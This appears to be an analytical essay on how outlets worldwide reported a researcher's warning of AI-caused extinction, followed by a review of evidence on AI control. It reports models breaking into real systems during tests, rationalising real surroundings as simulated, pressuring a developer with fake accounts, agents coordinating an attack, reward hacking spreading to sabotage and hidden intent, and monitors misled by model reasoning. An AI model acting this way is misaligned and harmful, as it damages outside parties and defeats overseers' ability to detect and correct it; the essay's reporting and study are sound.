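Zeng, in Newtalk, gave the same deadline as the post. The headline ends 2030年前恐出事 ("something may go wrong before 2030"), and in the opening paragraph Coxon warns that the race between Anthropic and OpenAI may threaten human survival before 2030. The event is milder than in the original, because something can threaten human survival without killing anybody. Zeng also presented the belief as Coxon's own and left out the colleagues Coxon was describing.

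udn Global put "kill everyone within 10 years" (10年內殺死所有人) in quotation marks in its headline, so the phrase looks like Coxon's own words. The killing is as blunt as in the post, but the deadline has moved to September 2036.

SunMedia, whose report appeared on the Taiwanese portal Yam News, gives two different deadlines. In the headline and first sentence, it writes that AI threatens to destroy humanity within ten years. In the next paragraph, it writes that people in the industry believe AI might end human civilization "before the end of this century" (本世紀末前).

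That paragraph follows Coxon's post closely, and its reference to the end of the century appears where Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", between the statement that people building AI believe in the danger and the denial that this is marketing. So it is a mistranslation of "decade", not a separate forecast. Perhaps the translator made the error because 世紀末 ("end of the century") is a stock phrase in Chinese and there is no equally familiar one for the end of a decade. Nobody noticed that the article's two deadlines were 64 years apart.

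| Wording | Where it appears | Latest date | Time from the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| "by the end of the decade" | Coxon's post | about 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
| "before 2030" | Newtalk | end of 2029 | just over 3 years |
| "within 10 years" | udn Global; also SunMedia's headline | September 2036 | 10 years |
| "before the end of this century" | SunMedia, second paragraph | end of 2100 | 74 years |

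A child born on the day of the post would be 3 at the end of 2029, 10 in September 2036 and 74 at the end of 2100. Parents and governments might act very differently on those three warnings.

The period matters even more when a probability is attached to it. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. If the figure were exactly 10% and the risk were the same every year, the chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.9^0.33, or about 3.4%, by Coxon's deadline at the end of 2029, and 1 − 0.9^7.43, or about 54%, by the end of 2100. The real risk would not be constant, since Hubinger is worried about systems that do not exist yet. But on this simple model, a writer who applies the 10% to Coxon's deadline roughly triples the estimate, and one who applies it to the end of the century makes it far too low.

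### Where else ten years turned up

The ten-year version was common outside Taiwan too. Financial News' *AI Could Destroy Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026), an English-language article from a South Korean newspaper, uses it in its headline. Below the headline, the article quotes Coxon as saying that the situation could be beyond control by the end of next year. Together, the headline and quote imply a gap of almost nine years between losing control and the latest date for destruction. In Coxon's version the gap is about two years, which leaves much less time to recover from a mistake.

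The headline of Hong's (홍, 2026) article for the South Korean site Insight, *“AI가 10년내 인류 죽일 것”* ("AI will kill humanity within 10 years"), went further. Its verb ending makes it a plain prediction, dropping "could" as well as the date. The summary is more careful, saying that Coxon warned of the *possibility* of human extinction within ten years. As with NOWnews, people who read only the headline saw the stronger claim.

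Not all of these changes are mistranslations, since a headline writer can alter the meaning in any language by shortening a phrase. Williamson (2026) wrote *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* in English for the British outlet Novara Media. The article quotes the post correctly a few lines below the headline, but the headline changes "the decade" to "a decade", which is easy to miss and adds almost seven years.

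The same thing happened in Chinese. In *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职*, which the business and technology site Huxiu took from a WeChat account, Yin (尹, 2026) correctly wrote 本十年末 ("the end of this decade"), but the headline has 十年内 ("within ten years"). Both phrases contain 十年, and only the surrounding characters distinguish a date from a length of time. Yin does not mention Hubinger, so Hubinger's estimate is a less likely source of the ten years here than at NOWnews.

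The body of Bangkok Biznews' *Anthropic เตือน เอไออาจคร่าชีวิตมนุษย์ใน 10 ปี* (2026) distinguishes Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, from Hubinger's, the next ten years. Thai has a separate word for a decade, ทศวรรษ, which may have helped.

The best Chinese version of the sentence is in *AI几年内可毁灭人类？* (2026), from Red Star News, an outlet owned by a media group in Chengdu. It says that AI's developers sincerely believe AI could destroy us all by the end of this decade, with "around 2030" in brackets. This attributes the belief to the right people, keeps the "could" and makes the date clear. The headline's "within a few years" is also fair, since the end of the decade was three or four years away. The only error is in a hashtag, which says AI may destroy humanity *in* 2030, as if Coxon had named the year.

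### Names, jobs and quotations

*Press Enter And Then Sit Back* (2026), an editorial in the Free Press Journal, an English-language newspaper in Mumbai, misspells Jacob Coxon's surname as "Coxen" in its summary, keywords and first paragraph, and as "Coxin" in the second. The misspellings don't affect the editorial's argument, but a reader who wants to check what Coxon wrote has to guess the correct name first.

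According to the same editorial, Coxon asked others to follow him out of Anthropic. In his thread, most of which NDTV quoted, he instead asked researchers at the laboratories whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". They could call for different conditions without resigning. Yin also quoted Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, who praised Coxon's courage but thought resigning was not necessarily right for everybody.

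NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, also made a mistake, writing in its first sentence that Coxon left Anthropic "after a three-year stint". He had been there for about two months, so the mistake greatly exaggerates how long he had observed Anthropic's culture. NDTV then quoted the line that corrects it.

Clarke (2026) reported for Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, that a researcher had left the industry, but the headline, *'AI could kill all humans!' warns Anthropic executive*, attributes the quotation to an executive. The quoted words, including the exclamation mark, are from Hubinger's reply to Coxon. Because the photograph shows Coxon, most readers would conclude that he was an executive and had said them.

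The udn Global summary describes X as "Twitter, formerly called X", which is backwards. It also dates the resignation to 9 September, which is defensible because of the time difference.

Red Star News handled the deadline well but added material that is hard to find in the thread. It said the race has led companies to weaken or cancel safety reviews, and that alignment work resembles a public relations exercise. NDTV quoted Coxon as saying that Anthropic understands the stakes but is "locked in a race to get there first". He was accusing Anthropic of bad judgement under pressure. The claim that companies cancelled safety reviews is much more specific and would need evidence. Red Star News does not clearly separate its own commentary from what Coxon disclosed, so readers can easily attribute all of it to him.

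*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), an analysis for the Indian site Newslaundry, credited Coxon with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. It then quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who thought 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". Hinton's remark supports the number, but the number came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic when he gave it. The reverse probably happened at NOWnews, where Hubinger's time span ended up beside a description of Coxon.

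*‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), from India's Open Magazine, avoids these mistakes even though it appeared on 9 September, the day after the post. It describes Hubinger's "number" as "personal" in a section heading and explains that he was not announcing an official Anthropic probability. It also notes that outsiders cannot verify Coxon's claim about what executives say in private.

### What the articles put first

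Jeong's article for iNews24, which covers the New York hearing, is the closest of these to a plain news report. Its headline translates as "Former Anthropic researcher: 'At this rate, humanity may not be able to control AI'". The phrase 이대로면 ("at this rate") is a good equivalent of Coxon's "on the current path". 못할 수도 ("may not be able to") is weaker than "more likely than not", but Jeong gives the stronger probability in the body of the article.

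The headline mentions extinction in its second line, after 최악엔 ("at worst"), which matches the order of the testimony. Jeong also credited Bloomberg among other sources, so Korean readers could check the report against another one.

The article's weakness is that it quotes only Coxon. It leaves out the company staff who defended their work at the same hearing and another former insider who gave a lower probability. The remedies it reports are also Coxon's. He wanted companies to slow down frontier models, and he thought a kill switch might help in the short term but would not make AI safe in the long term. Jeong explained what a kill switch is, which many reports did not.

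Bangkok Biznews, a Thai business newspaper, opened with a translation of Hubinger's statement that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. The article then explained that he works on keeping very capable AI in line with what people want and is not an outside critic. Leading with him makes sense because his specialty is closer to the question of control than Coxon's work on pretraining.

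Hubinger was replying to Coxon, but Bangkok Biznews left out the opening words of the reply, in which Hubinger agreed with Coxon, and wrote that Hubinger's warning came at the same time as Coxon's resignation. The reply therefore reads like an independent warning. The two men did agree, and each had his own knowledge, but Hubinger might not have spoken that night if Coxon had not posted first.

The Thai headline goes further and credits the warning to Anthropic itself. This is partly excusable, since Hubinger held a senior post and nobody at the company seems to have contradicted him. But it would be far more startling for a company to officially put the chance of killing everyone above 10% than for an employee to give that number as his own view. The headline needed a note like Open Magazine's footnote, which says the number is personal.

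In other ways the Thai article is careful. It reports Hubinger's later explanation that the risk from present models is low and that he fears a superintelligence created by AI improving itself. It then describes that process step by step. None of the article's four key points mentions a sceptic. The last gives the remedy of slowing the development of advanced AI so that people have time to prepare oversight.

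Zhou (周, 2026) framed the story differently in *三大AI巨头齐呼刹车* ("Three AI giants all call for the brakes"). The essay comes from the Chinese commentary outlet 冰川思想库, which uploaded it to the portal ifeng. According to a notice under the text, ifeng only provides storage, so the essay is not evidence of ifeng's editorial line.

Zhou opened with the uproar over Coxon's post but argued that people are really nervous because of a series of recent incidents, not a departing researcher's pessimism. Most of the essay is about one of them, the OpenAI test in July that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Zhou, 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible and the agents had no option to give up. About 1,200 agents began sharing information through a service meant for downloading software components. OpenAI's staff realized what had happened only after Hugging Face detected the attack.

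This choice gives readers something easier to verify than Coxon's private fears, because investigators can check what happened in a test. Zhou then describes the incident in very human terms. The agents have a "leader" and a suicide squad, obey the collective and keep its secret. Zhou calls such a story moving until one remembers that the characters are AI agents. The description is engaging, but it also encourages readers to see loyalty and courage in software that was trying to get a high score.

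The essay takes its moral from a famous line in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, that the obstacle to survival is arrogance, not weakness or ignorance. For Zhou, the arrogance is believing that people can control AI for ever. One failed test, however alarming, cannot show that this belief is wrong, because the belief is about the future. Zhou's charge also differs from Coxon's, which was that companies were taking an avoidable gamble. Blaming human arrogance in general makes it harder to say who should do what next.

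Zhou is also pessimistic about remedies. The essay describes a voluntary slowdown as a gentlemen's agreement that will be waste paper once companies look at their balance sheets. Zhou wrote that when OpenAI paused one model's training over safety, it moved the computing power to other training. Zhou doubts that outside regulators can supervise systems when even the makers do not know how those systems will carry out a task. The essay includes no sceptics, and its longest direct quotations are from the novel and the agents' logs.

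Several of these articles refer to films. Zhou's essay includes stills from *Ex Machina*, *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2*. udn Global also uses a *Terminator* picture, but cautions in the caption that the dangers under discussion are probably unlike those in the film. The Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu opens its editorial with *Teri Baaton Mein Aisa Uljha Jiya*, a 2024 film in which a human falls in love with a robot.

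Deshbandhu's headline, "AI slipping out of human control", uses the present continuous to describe a loss of control that is under way but not complete. This wording is more definite than Coxon's forecast and less final than NOWnews's "simply cannot". A tag on the page names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so he probably has a part in the argument. Only the headline, the opening line and the tag were available, and they don't show whether the editorial quotes a sceptic or proposes a remedy.

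Another Hindi editorial, Naya India's *अनियंत्रित छोड़ना ठीक नहीं* (2026), has a headline that means "Leaving it uncontrolled is not right". The news in its summary is Hubinger's estimate, which the newspaper calls a sensation. The headline is a judgement about what people ought to do. अनियंत्रित can mean either "out of control" or "unregulated", and "leaving" points to regulation, because people do not usually *leave* a machine uncontrolled if they have no means of controlling it. The headline therefore implies that somebody can act, although the summary does not specify who.

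The Free Press Journal's editorial starts with "Is it all over for us, the invincible human race?" and compares AI programs to defiant children. It paraphrases Coxon and mentions two other resignations, by Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind. These usefully show that Coxon was not alone, but the editorial gives neither man's reasons.

The editorial mentions sceptics but doesn't name them or give their arguments. After Coxon's warning about the end of the decade, it adds that others "have pointed out there is no such danger". "Pointed out" normally introduces something true, so taken literally the phrase concedes that the danger doesn't exist. The editorial then asks "But who knows?" and remains alarmed. Near the end it complains that investors have put more than $13 trillion into AI companies with little to show for it, although the two preceding paragraphs describe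 experts' alarm at AI's abilities and OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. It ends with the words "we are sitting ducks" and offers no remedy of its own, though it mentions experts who want companies to go slow.

| Article | What comes first | Who is quoted or paraphrased | Sceptic | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNews24 | Coxon's testimony | Coxon | None | Slower frontier models; kill switch as a short-term measure |
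| Bangkok Biznews | Hubinger's fear for all humans | Hubinger, Coxon | None in the key points | A slowdown, to prepare oversight |
| Zhou, on ifeng | Reaction to Coxon, then recent incidents | Coxon, Amodei, AI agents' logs, a novel | None | None; expects a voluntary slowdown to fail |
| Deshbandhu (headline and opening line) | A film about love for a robot | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Free Press Journal | "Is it all over for us?" | Coxon, OpenAI's chief scientist | Unnamed | None of its own |
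| Newslaundry (opening part) | Real danger or business ploy? | Coxon, heads of AI companies, Hinton | Unnamed people who suspect a trick | Amodei's call to slow down |

Zeng's Newtalk article covered disagreement about the risk better than most of these. It listed estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher (99.99%), Amodei (10% to 25%) and Elon Musk (about 20%). It also reported that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such numbers wild guesses and the risk far lower than that of nuclear war. Readers who see estimates as far apart as 10% and 99.99% may well suspect that LeCun is right about the numbers, whatever they think of the danger.

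### The industry's motives

Samrat X and Sharma asked whether AI might kill us all, or whether the heads of the AI companies were raising the fear because it suited their business. They found three groups in the debate: people who believe the danger is real, people who think the companies are trying to fool everyone, and people who do not know. They proposed a fourth group, which includes them, of people who think both that the bosses may be trying to fool us and that AI may kill us.

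Axios reported critics arguing that a frightening warning could benefit a company in at least two ways. A product that could destroy humanity must be very powerful, so talk of danger may raise the company's value. The warning may also lead to regulation that only large companies can afford. A Deshbandhu article published four days after the editorial expresses a similar suspicion in its headline, which translates as "Bets on profit and power amid the dangers from AI". But its introduction is about people misusing technology rather than losing control of it.

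Critics could point to the timing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a value that Yin put at up to $2 trillion. Yin found it awkward that the company was asking the world to believe both that ever stronger AI would earn enough to justify that price and that it might have to slow down or stop if AI became too dangerous. Yin wondered whether Anthropic would keep its safety promises once doing so became expensive.

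This awkwardness makes the simple hype theory less convincing. Investors may pay more if they hear that a company's product is powerful, but they have a reason to pay less if they hear that the company may have to stop improving it. Coxon's post also warned that the staff have no plan for making superintelligence safe and accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, claims that a marketing department would not normally ask an employee to make.

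The regulation theory is harder to dismiss. If every frontier company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. NDTV reported that Musk had called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" in July. Amodei's proposal for a shared slowdown would therefore suit Anthropic commercially, even if he made it entirely out of fear. It would also suit OpenAI to the extent that OpenAI was ahead of everybody else.

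If the leaders do have selfish motives, that is a reason to give their warning less weight, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. Samrat X and Sharma are right about this, and it is the most useful idea in any of these articles. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and we should go back to the probability we assigned to the danger before the warning, whether high or low.

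The case for danger also has to rest on something other than the word of chief executives. Samrat X and Sharma turned to academic researchers, chiefly Hinton, and described a "broad consensus" that superintelligent systems may be developed and may escape control. Hinton's support is some evidence, but in the same quotation he said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. LeCun's dissent, which Zeng included, is enough to make "broad consensus" too strong. LeCun also runs an AI company, so anyone who discounts Amodei's view for self-interest should discount LeCun's somewhat too.

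Coxon is a better witness than the executives in this respect. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. That statement doesn't cover OpenAI, where he had spent most of the previous three years, and he might gain in other ways, such as through fame. But giving up shares in a company on the verge of such a large public offering is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

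Coxon's sincerity did not make him right, since people often give up money for mistaken beliefs. But it does support his account of his colleagues, because he had less reason than they did to slant it. He wrote that senior people sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If the companies were exaggerating the danger for profit, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private.

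Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but none of it is conclusive. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. The reporters thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but admitted that outsiders cannot check warnings this vague. Marks still worked at Anthropic, and some of the people Axios interviewed may own shares, so a determined critic could discount their views too.

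Motive matters more when somebody proposes a remedy, because a rule can protect both the public and the company that suggested it. How much it protects each depends on the details. Even if Amodei is right about the danger, outsiders have good reason to ask who would write the shared limits he wants and whether a new company could meet them. Coxon's suggestion is less convenient for the leading companies. He wrote in the thread that preventing a global race might require costly steps, "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

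NDTV and Yin both reported that suggestion, but they differed on how optimistic he was. NDTV wrote that he was not optimistic about companies coordinating fast enough. Yin wrote that he was optimistic about coordination between laboratories, because the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement more feasible. Both accounts can be true, since he seems to have been hopeful about the American companies and doubtful about preventing a race between countries. Yin also told Chinese readers that the arrival of Chinese competitors was part of the pressure he described. Zhou is scornful of Silicon Valley's promises but does not name any Chinese AI company in the essay.

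## Whether the evidence supports "we cannot control it"

The NOWnews headline has a former OpenAI researcher declaring that "we simply cannot control" AI. A reader could take that to mean at least three things:

- Developers have no method that guarantees which goals a model ends up with.
- Present models sometimes act against the restrictions that people place on them.
- People could not stop a future superintelligence.

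Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A company that cannot guarantee a model's goals may still be able to switch it off, and a model getting around a restriction today may be poor evidence of how a far stronger system would behave.

There is good evidence that developers cannot guarantee control over AI, and much of it comes from Anthropic. The incidents of 2026 show that current models sometimes act against restrictions. They only partly support the claim that nobody can control these models, because the worst of the incidents happened with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic could still cut off its models' internet access afterwards. The claim about superintelligence rests on arguments and forecasts.

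### Why developers cannot guarantee a model's goals

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to get past its coding tests instead of writing good code. Training then strengthens whatever tendency produced that behaviour.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper, Anthropic's researchers studied how far the effects can spread. "Misalignment" is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers intended, and "RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development. It learned to cheat, as they expected. They then tested it in situations where cheating at code was irrelevant.

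An experimental model that had been taught to cheat also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do those things, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. According to the IBTimes headline, the model hid dangerous intent 70% of the time. That figure is for the experimental model and is not an estimate for the Claude that customers use.

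The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations. It then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

Some remedies did work. The researchers could prevent the cheating, make the safety training more varied, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which stopped the habit from spreading to other behaviour. So the paper is evidence that training can produce goals nobody asked for, and that developers can reduce the problem once they know about it. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers caused it deliberately.

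Anthropic has since investigated a case that it did not set up. Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, did real damage during a test while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic searched its training data and its models back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of this slanted reasoning and found no definitive root cause. Adding more alignment exercises to training did make the problem rarer. The company can therefore reduce a fault without knowing its cause, which is useful but falls far short of guaranteeing that it can control its models.

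The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also fits a company that has no such guarantee. If Anthropic could verify a model's goals, it could base its whole safety case on that. Instead it argues in layers. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally, and it gives four supporting arguments:

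| Ground for the argument | How unlikely it makes hidden, general misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments in which people deliberately train bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models had | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Four moderately strong arguments can together make a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the evidence from the tests, and also the argument from earlier models to the extent that Anthropic's experience of them came from tests. If this kind of hidden misalignment existed, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other defences would prevent a catastrophe.

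Developers infer the goals of present models from behaviour, as people do with one another, and the inference can be wrong. Coxon's "do not yet know how" describes this accurately. The evidence does not mean that the models' goals are mostly bad.

### What the models did in 2026

The companies' disclosures began with the OpenAI test in July that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found incidents too.

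| Disclosed | Model | What happened | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents | Left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Intrusion into a real company |
| 30 July | Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a security firm's database | 15 outside systems installed the software |
| 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with an invented target | Bulk copying of user data; deleted records |
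| 30 July | Unreleased Anthropic model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | Unauthorized access |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 | Used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code | Unauthorized actions on the live internet |
| 9 September | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorized access |
| September | OpenAI models | Six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour | Varied by case |
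| 9 October | Several Claude models | Got round limits on real websites and servers | "Minimal", by Anthropic's account |

The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records all came from cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a target computer. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described the cause as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that protect the released versions, which is normal in such exercises.

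So people made serious mistakes before any model did. In July Anthropic relied heavily on this explanation, describing the incidents as closer to operational failures by a model that mistook the real internet for part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, writing that it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

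Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded from these experiments that the model had reasoned towards the answer that let it continue.

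The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when researchers added hints that it lacked permission. The unreleased model stopped as soon as it worked out that the accounts were real, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode, it kept attacking on most attempts.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is roughly one transcript in 69 million, and the rate is this low because the circumstances are rare. Only about 2% of the transcripts, 9.2 million, contained enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and models rarely have any reason to attack somebody. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the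 time.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement if it is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body whose testing produced the August incident, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed over whether the newer models had received better training or had noticed that they were in a test. Anthropic leans towards training, but admitted that in every harmful run the newer models had first correctly described their surroundings as simulated.

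Coxon's testimony on 5 October came four days before the next disclosure. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on somebody else's server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- reaching data that should have required a fee or an access token;
- getting round the limits on a tool for reading web pages.

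Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a police site suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it marked as spam, and no investigator had received it.

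The harm was small, but the case weakens one of Anthropic's reassurances. In September the company had said the behaviour behind the break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But nobody had told Haiku to attack anything. Anthropic calls most of the October behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is similar to the recklessness it found in September, but milder.

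Outsiders also cannot work out how often persistence occurs. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed, and that every finding was the company's own.

### Could people stop them?

Anthropic responded to the October cases by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. It also said it was changing its training. Cutting off access is a crude form of control, but nobody reported that a model prevented the company from doing it.

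Some finer controls also existed by then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes an automatic filter that checks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. Anthropic said the filter blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. When the company tried its live blocking systems on the earlier incidents, the systems reliably caught the behaviour.

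Anthropic also uses monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, and these did worse. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's own account can fail when that account is wrong.

Detection was also slow. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light in August, after the first search had missed it. A seven-month delay makes a control that works once somebody has noticed the problem much less useful.

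Earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, studied a worse possibility, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It asked whether a company's agents could set up a "rogue deployment", running without the company's knowledge or control. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary of the study, reports that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust. If that is right, a company that looked for a rogue deployment could probably have shut it down. The study did not examine whether AI might undermine human control indirectly, and stronger models have appeared since March.

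For present systems, then, NOWnews's "simply cannot" is too strong. The Ukrainian site InternetUA worded the claim better in its headline, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents") (Сизов, 2026). The word "reliably" (надійно) limits the claim to what the incidents support.

### How likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is

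Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its current models as "low". In April it rated the risk for its Mythos Preview model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By then Anthropic had found errors in its own training, monitoring and security, and it wrote that this level of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

The rating went up in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company had become less sure of its earlier judgement, which is a reasonable response when tests fail to predict something important, but it did not say it had discovered a new danger. On 22 September, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

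This is compatible with Coxon's warning. "Low" describes the risk from existing models, while Coxon's "more likely than not" is about where the current path leads. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low and said he feared superintelligence instead.

Anthropic has an interest in assessing its own products favorably, but outsiders have checked some of its work, under limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, is based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. In September, before the METR review appeared, Anthropic announced a separate agreement for METR to investigate the break-ins in more depth, with access to staff and transcripts.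 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately encouraging, assuming the company had not quietly left out the worst.

### The case that nobody could stop a superintelligence

The case for this combines the lack of a guarantee with an expectation about speed. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Recursive self-improvement speeds up progress until it produces a superintelligence.
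2. Developers still cannot guarantee such a system's goals, so it may pursue something people do not want.
3. Being shut down would stop it from reaching almost any goal, so it has a reason to resist.
4. A system that is better than people at planning, persuasion and computer security would probably succeed.

Progress speeds up if each improvement in AI's research ability speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next improvement. Suppose the first doubling of that ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2, or 9 months, and the third takes 6.75. On paper, this produces an explosion, with infinitely many doublings within four years. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes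 27, so progress slows down even though recursive self-improvement is still happening.

Evidence from inside Anthropic is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research and a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks from an unreleased model. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In September, it still considered Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and its internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for any sustained period.

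METR examined the same question with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. If the developer and its reviewer cannot be sure whether the threshold has been crossed, it gives little help in judging how close an intelligence explosion is.

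### Researchers who doubt it

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that people who expect runaway self-improvement have not given strong enough reasons for it. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, and research can be held up by its slowest step. If AI did half of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, progress would only double in speed. Experiments that need months of computing time would slow research in this way however clever the researcher was.

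People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI systems doing research, unlike human researchers, can be copied in large numbers and could also speed up the slow steps. Both points are plausible, but they depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. Even without a fast explosion, people could gradually lose control to systems that improve at today's pace, though they would have more time to notice.

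Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, and they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can do to the world. People decide how much power to give a system, and they can restrict its permissions, monitor its behaviour and build in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system that badly misreads its instructions to fail in small ways before anyone trusts it with something important.

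The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Isolation from the internet would have prevented the four break-ins, so ordinary engineering would have been enough. The models also failed in tests rather than while running a power grid. But a leading company with a strong interest in safety got the isolation wrong, and its checks before release did not show how serious the misalignment was. Ordinary precautions protect people only if companies take them every time, and a much stronger system might need only one lapse to escape control.

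Yann LeCun disputes that an intelligent machine would resist people at all. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because evolution gave them a drive to survive and compete. AI did not evolve that way, so greater intelligence need not give it that drive.

The usual reply is that a machine without a drive to dominate can still seek money, access and continued operation if they help it finish its task. Mythos 5 behaved a little like this when it looked for money to pay for something the exercise seemed to require. Still, Anthropic found no sign in the break-ins of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to avoid oversight, which is what LeCun would predict. Anthropic has described more worrying behaviour in simulations, where models went against a user's instructions in order to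 protect another model or steer a human co-worker. It has also reported substantial progress on an earlier set of simulations in which models resorted to blackmail.

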